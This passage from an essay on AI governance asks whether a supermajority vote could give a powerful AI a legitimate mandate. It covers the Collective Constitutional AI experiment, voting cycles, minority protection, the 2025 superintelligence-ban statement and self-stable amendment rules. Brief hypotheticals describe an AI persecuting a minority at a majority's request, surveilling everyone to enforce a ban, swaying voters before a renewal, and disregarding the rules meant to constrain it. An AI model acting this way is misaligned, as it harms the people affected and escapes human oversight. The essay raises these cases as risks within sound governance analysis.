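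Statistical analysis split the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, so an accepted statement needed the agreement of at least 72.3 per cent of each group, or about 85 per cent of each if the groups agreed equally.

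This was a demanding quota, and it protected the smaller group more than a single count of all the votes would have. But nobody had chosen it in advance. Anthropic's list of principles contained 95 distinct ideas, so Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, partly to make sure the training would work. If Anthropic's list had been longer, they would have had to include statements with lower scores, which would have lowered the quota.

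The vote had no explicit fallback. People judged each statement by itself, without comparing it to Anthropic's wording or a rival statement, and they did not vote on the finished text. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains 75 principles, some of which can conflict. One favours open answers "without filter", while another forbids showing users how to harm themselves. Huang and colleagues left the model to handle such conflicts, and wrote that in practice these choices would need much more human input.

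The electorate was also narrow. It was roughly representative of American adults by age, sex, income and region, but it excluded anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends.

At best, the exercise produced baseline approval for separate clauses. Its effect on the model was also modest. Only about half of the ideas in the public text overlapped with Anthropic's, but people who compared models trained on the two texts found no significant difference in helpfulness. The public model did show less social bias in a standard test. None of this amounted to a mandate for sweeping power, and one of the principles the participants approved favours the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans".

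### Agreement through trade

The claim that people's wishes are too diverse for a supermajority mandate is plausible, but nobody has tested it by asking a large population to rank whole futures. A mandate would not require everyone to agree. An option that only a third of voters rank first can still win two-thirds of the vote against each alternative if the other voters split evenly between the two. If all the other voters opposed it, two-thirds of voters would have to rank it first.

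Deliberation might bring people closer together, but the Habermas machine's tests involved small groups agreeing on statements, which is far from billions of people agreeing on a future. Extrapolating people's wishes might reveal a shared ideal, or deeper disagreements than they have now. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that partial moral agreement combined with trade is more promising, because people who care about different things can each give up what matters less to them.

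Suppose there are three equal groups. One wants to settle space, one to restore wilderness and one to extend lifespans. Each group values its own project at 3 and each of the other two at −1.

| Projects carried out | Space group | Wilderness group | Lifespan group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Space and wilderness | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone prefers all three projects to none, so the full trade has unanimous baseline approval. But the space and wilderness groups would both gain by dropping the lifespan project, and together they have two-thirds of the votes. The lifespan group can then win over the space group by offering to support the space project alone. The other two groups would rather cancel that project too. With no projects left, everyone prefers the full trade again. So at a quota of exactly two-thirds, every package loses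 to another.

With a slightly higher quota, no other package can replace the full trade, which is the only one with enough support to pass against doing nothing. The quota has to be higher when there are more groups. Ten equal groups could make a similar trade, with each group valuing its own project at 10, but nine of them would gain by dropping the tenth group's project, and only a quota above 90 per cent would stop them.

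Trade can thus produce a plan that everyone prefers to the status quo and that no alternative beats. It does not produce a supermajority winner, because two-thirds of the voters in the first example would still prefer the deal that leaves out the lifespan project. This objection does not refute the sceptic's third premise, but the premise matters less if a widely approved and unbeaten plan is enough for a mandate.

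### A majority with nothing to lose

Even an outcome that beat every alternative in head-to-head majority votes could be monstrous. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if an AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. An AI that always carried out the Condorcet winner would hurt them. A maximal lottery would not prevent this, because it picks a Condorcet winner with certainty.

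In ordinary politics, a majority with such a weak preference would drop it, since persecuting half the population could start a civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk and the burden of carrying out the persecution, so even a weak preference would be enough for the majority to go ahead. Yudkowsky had worried about an 80 per cent majority that disenfranchised the rest, while Cederborg's example involves a smaller majority that has little interest in the outcome.

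A higher quota protects large minorities. With a quota of 67 votes out of 100, a group needs 34 people to block a plan to hurt it, and with a quota of 90 it needs 11. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a 90 per cent quota would still leave groups of up to 820 million unable to block a plan that everyone else supported. A proportional veto would let smaller groups block the outcomes they feared most, if the ballot contained enough outcomes they liked better.

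The protection also depends on the fallback, which is what the AI does if no proposal passes. If the AI were already hurting the 49 per cent, a 67-vote rule would let any 34 persecutors block a proposal to stop it.

Cederborg argues that requiring everyone's consent would rule out every option, because among billions of people any action makes somebody worse off, and so does inaction. Some people would object because they want others to suffer. With a quota of 90 out of 100, the majority could ignore ten such fanatics, but it could also ignore ten victims.

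One version of coherent extrapolated volition gives minorities bargaining power in another way. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate as if a random draw would settle any vote. A narrow majority can't count on winning, so it has a reason to compromise. But Cederborg points out that this rewards malice. Suppose that one of 100 delegates wants everyone else to be tortured. If talks fail, there is a 1 per cent chance that this will happen, so the other 99 will concede a great deal to avoid it, and they will concede more if the torture is worse.

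Cederborg proposes giving each person real influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he no longer does. An AI that does what the group wants must change Dave, while one that gives him this influence must leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that an AI that is safe for individuals cannot simply do what a group wants.

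This is a strong argument for some protections that no vote can override, but it does not establish how far they should extend. As Cederborg says, an AI that wanted to hurt someone could target whatever that person cared about, which might include other people, animals or a landscape. A rule that protected all of these would give everyone a veto over much of the world, but if the rule covered only the person's own body and mind, the AI could still hurt them by harming other things they cared about.

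### Bans and the 2025 superintelligence statement

A mandate could also cover much less than a whole future. The table below compares four designs by the kinds of endorsement they might get.

| Design | Approval over a fallback | Unbeaten | Preferred to every rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on an agreed catastrophe | Likely | Likely | Likely only if there is one version of the ban |
| Temporary mandate | Easier than for a permanent one | Possible at a high quota | Unlikely |
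| Mandate for a procedure | Likely if people can't predict the result | Possible at a high quota | Unlikely |
| Self-stable amendment rule | Depends on the society | Yes, when voters use the rule itself | Not required |

Bans are the most promising candidates for a supermajority mandate because the largest majorities in the surveys opposed something, and because a vote between a ban and no ban cannot produce a cycle. People who agree on a ban may still disagree about how an AI should enforce it. An AI could treat a mandate to prevent human extinction as a reason to watch everyone all the time, which many of the mandate's supporters would reject.

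In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Prohibition would be the default until there was both broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories. The statement gives no figure for "strong" and does not specify which public has to agree.

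The choice of fallback could decide the outcome. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports an American poll that the institute released with the statement. In it, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. If people voted this way under a two-thirds rule, a proposal to introduce the ban would narrowly fail. If the ban were already in force, a proposal to lift it would get at most 36 per cent and also fail.

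Only 5 per cent in the poll supported the current unregulated development, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Fewer people agreed on any one replacement, with 73 per cent wanting robust regulation and 64 per cent wanting the delay. Even a large vote to lift the ban would not settle what goals to give the superintelligence.

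### Mandates that expire and mandates for a procedure

Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, is a more recent precedent. It began under interim agreements, and the definitive ones took effect nine years later. According to Forethought, the interim terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

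With an expiry date, the people who want to keep a mandate need a supermajority, rather than the people who want to end it. Suppose there are 100 voters and a quota of 67. A permanent mandate lasts until 67 people vote to repeal it, so 34 supporters can keep it in force. If the mandate lapses unless 67 people vote to renew it, 34 opponents can end it. Hesitant voters should therefore be more willing to approve a temporary mandate. If preferences form a cycle, successive mandates might also put different plans into effect in turn.

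This works only if people can undo what the AI has done, or at least stop it. The AI might also change voters' minds before the renewal, for better or worse. Twenty years could be a very long time for a system that thinks much faster than people, so Forethought suggests that a mandate could expire after a set amount of computation instead.

People could also give an AI a mandate to follow a procedure without knowing its outcome, much as Arbital's two scientists agree on an experiment. Such agreement is fragile if voters can predict the result. In the original three-voter cycle, each order of voting produces a different winner. If the voters could foresee this, a vote on the order would reproduce the same cycle. A procedure is more likely to keep its support when people can't tell whom it will favour, or when they value its fairness more than winning.

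Somebody must also choose the procedure for choosing procedures, since a democratic process cannot begin until someone has imposed its rules. Baum, citing Prasad, calls this the "democratic imposition problem." This problem may not matter in practice if people would keep the rules once they had the power to change them.

### Amendment rules that survive their own vote

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) study which voting rules would last on these terms. They call a quota self-stable if, under that quota, no other quota can get enough votes to replace it. In their model, people will vote between the status quo and a change, but for now each person knows only how likely they are to want the change. Each gets a benefit of 1 if their side wins and 0 if it loses.

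If everyone is equally likely to want change, everyone's ideal quota is a simple majority. This holds even in a very conservative society, because each person is still more likely to be in the majority than in the minority. A two-thirds quota would not last in such a society, since everyone would vote to lower it.

That result assumes that an unwanted change hurts as much as a wanted one helps, which Barbera and Jackson acknowledge might not be true. If an unwanted change does twice as much harm as a wanted one does good, the ideal quota for these identical voters is two-thirds. If it does nine times as much harm, the ideal quota is 90 per cent. People who thought a mistake by a powerful AI was far worse than a missed opportunity would therefore have a lasting reason to keep a high quota.

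In a mixed society, there may be no self-stable quota. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five people, whose ideal quotas are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 votes. At a quota of 4, four people vote to lower it to 3. At 3, three people vote to lower it to 2. At 2, the last two people have enough votes to raise it back to 3. Forbidding quotas below a majority ends the cycle and makes 3 self-stable.

Many constitutions instead have a separate, higher quota for changing the rules. The US Senate, for example, passes bills by a majority but needs two-thirds to change its rules. Barbera and Jackson proved that majority rule is stable in every society if changing it requires unanimity, because at least one person will always oppose raising the quota and at least one will oppose lowering it. Such a quota would not stop Cederborg's 51 per cent, who would still win the ordinary votes.

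If changing majority rule requires a two-thirds vote, majority rule is stable as long as at least a third of voters do not want a higher quota and at least a third do not want a lower one. This condition fails in a society of 16 people where 11 nearly always want change and 5 almost never do, because the 11 have more than two-thirds of the votes and would lower the quota.

In California, by contrast, school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 per cent with only 53.4 per cent of voters in favour. A two-thirds rule for an AI's goals would offer little protection if a simple majority of voters, or of a company's board, could repeal it.

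These results apply better to a council than to a vote of all humanity. Barbera and Jackson note that independent individual choices average out in a very large electorate. The share of people who want change is then almost certain in advance, which removes the uncertainty their model depends on.

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) also considers rules that give some people more power than others, with mostly discouraging results. Suppose that everyone is equally likely to favour or oppose any change, independently of the others, and that people who are indifferent between two voting rules might vote either way. Then dictatorship is the only rule sure to survive among those that never count extra support against a proposal and always follow a unanimous vote. Rules last better if indifferent voters stick with what they have, or if voters foresee that one change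 could lead to a worse one.

Gafni also found that even requiring a unanimous vote to change the quota may not protect a quota much above two-thirds. Suppose that 99 voters form three equal blocs and the quota is 70. Everyone expects a series of proposals, each supported by two blocs, with each bloc opposing a third of them. At a quota of 70, no proposal passes, so each voter gets their way a third of the time. If the quota were 66, every proposal would pass, and each voter would get their way two-thirds of the time. All 99 would therefore vote to lower the quota, unless an unwanted change did more than twice as much harm as a wanted one did good.

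Gafni doubts that a separate amendment rule offers much protection. Whoever wins the ordinary votes controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the amendment rule ineffective. An AI with sweeping power could do the same, so the rule would protect people only as long as the AI obeyed it.
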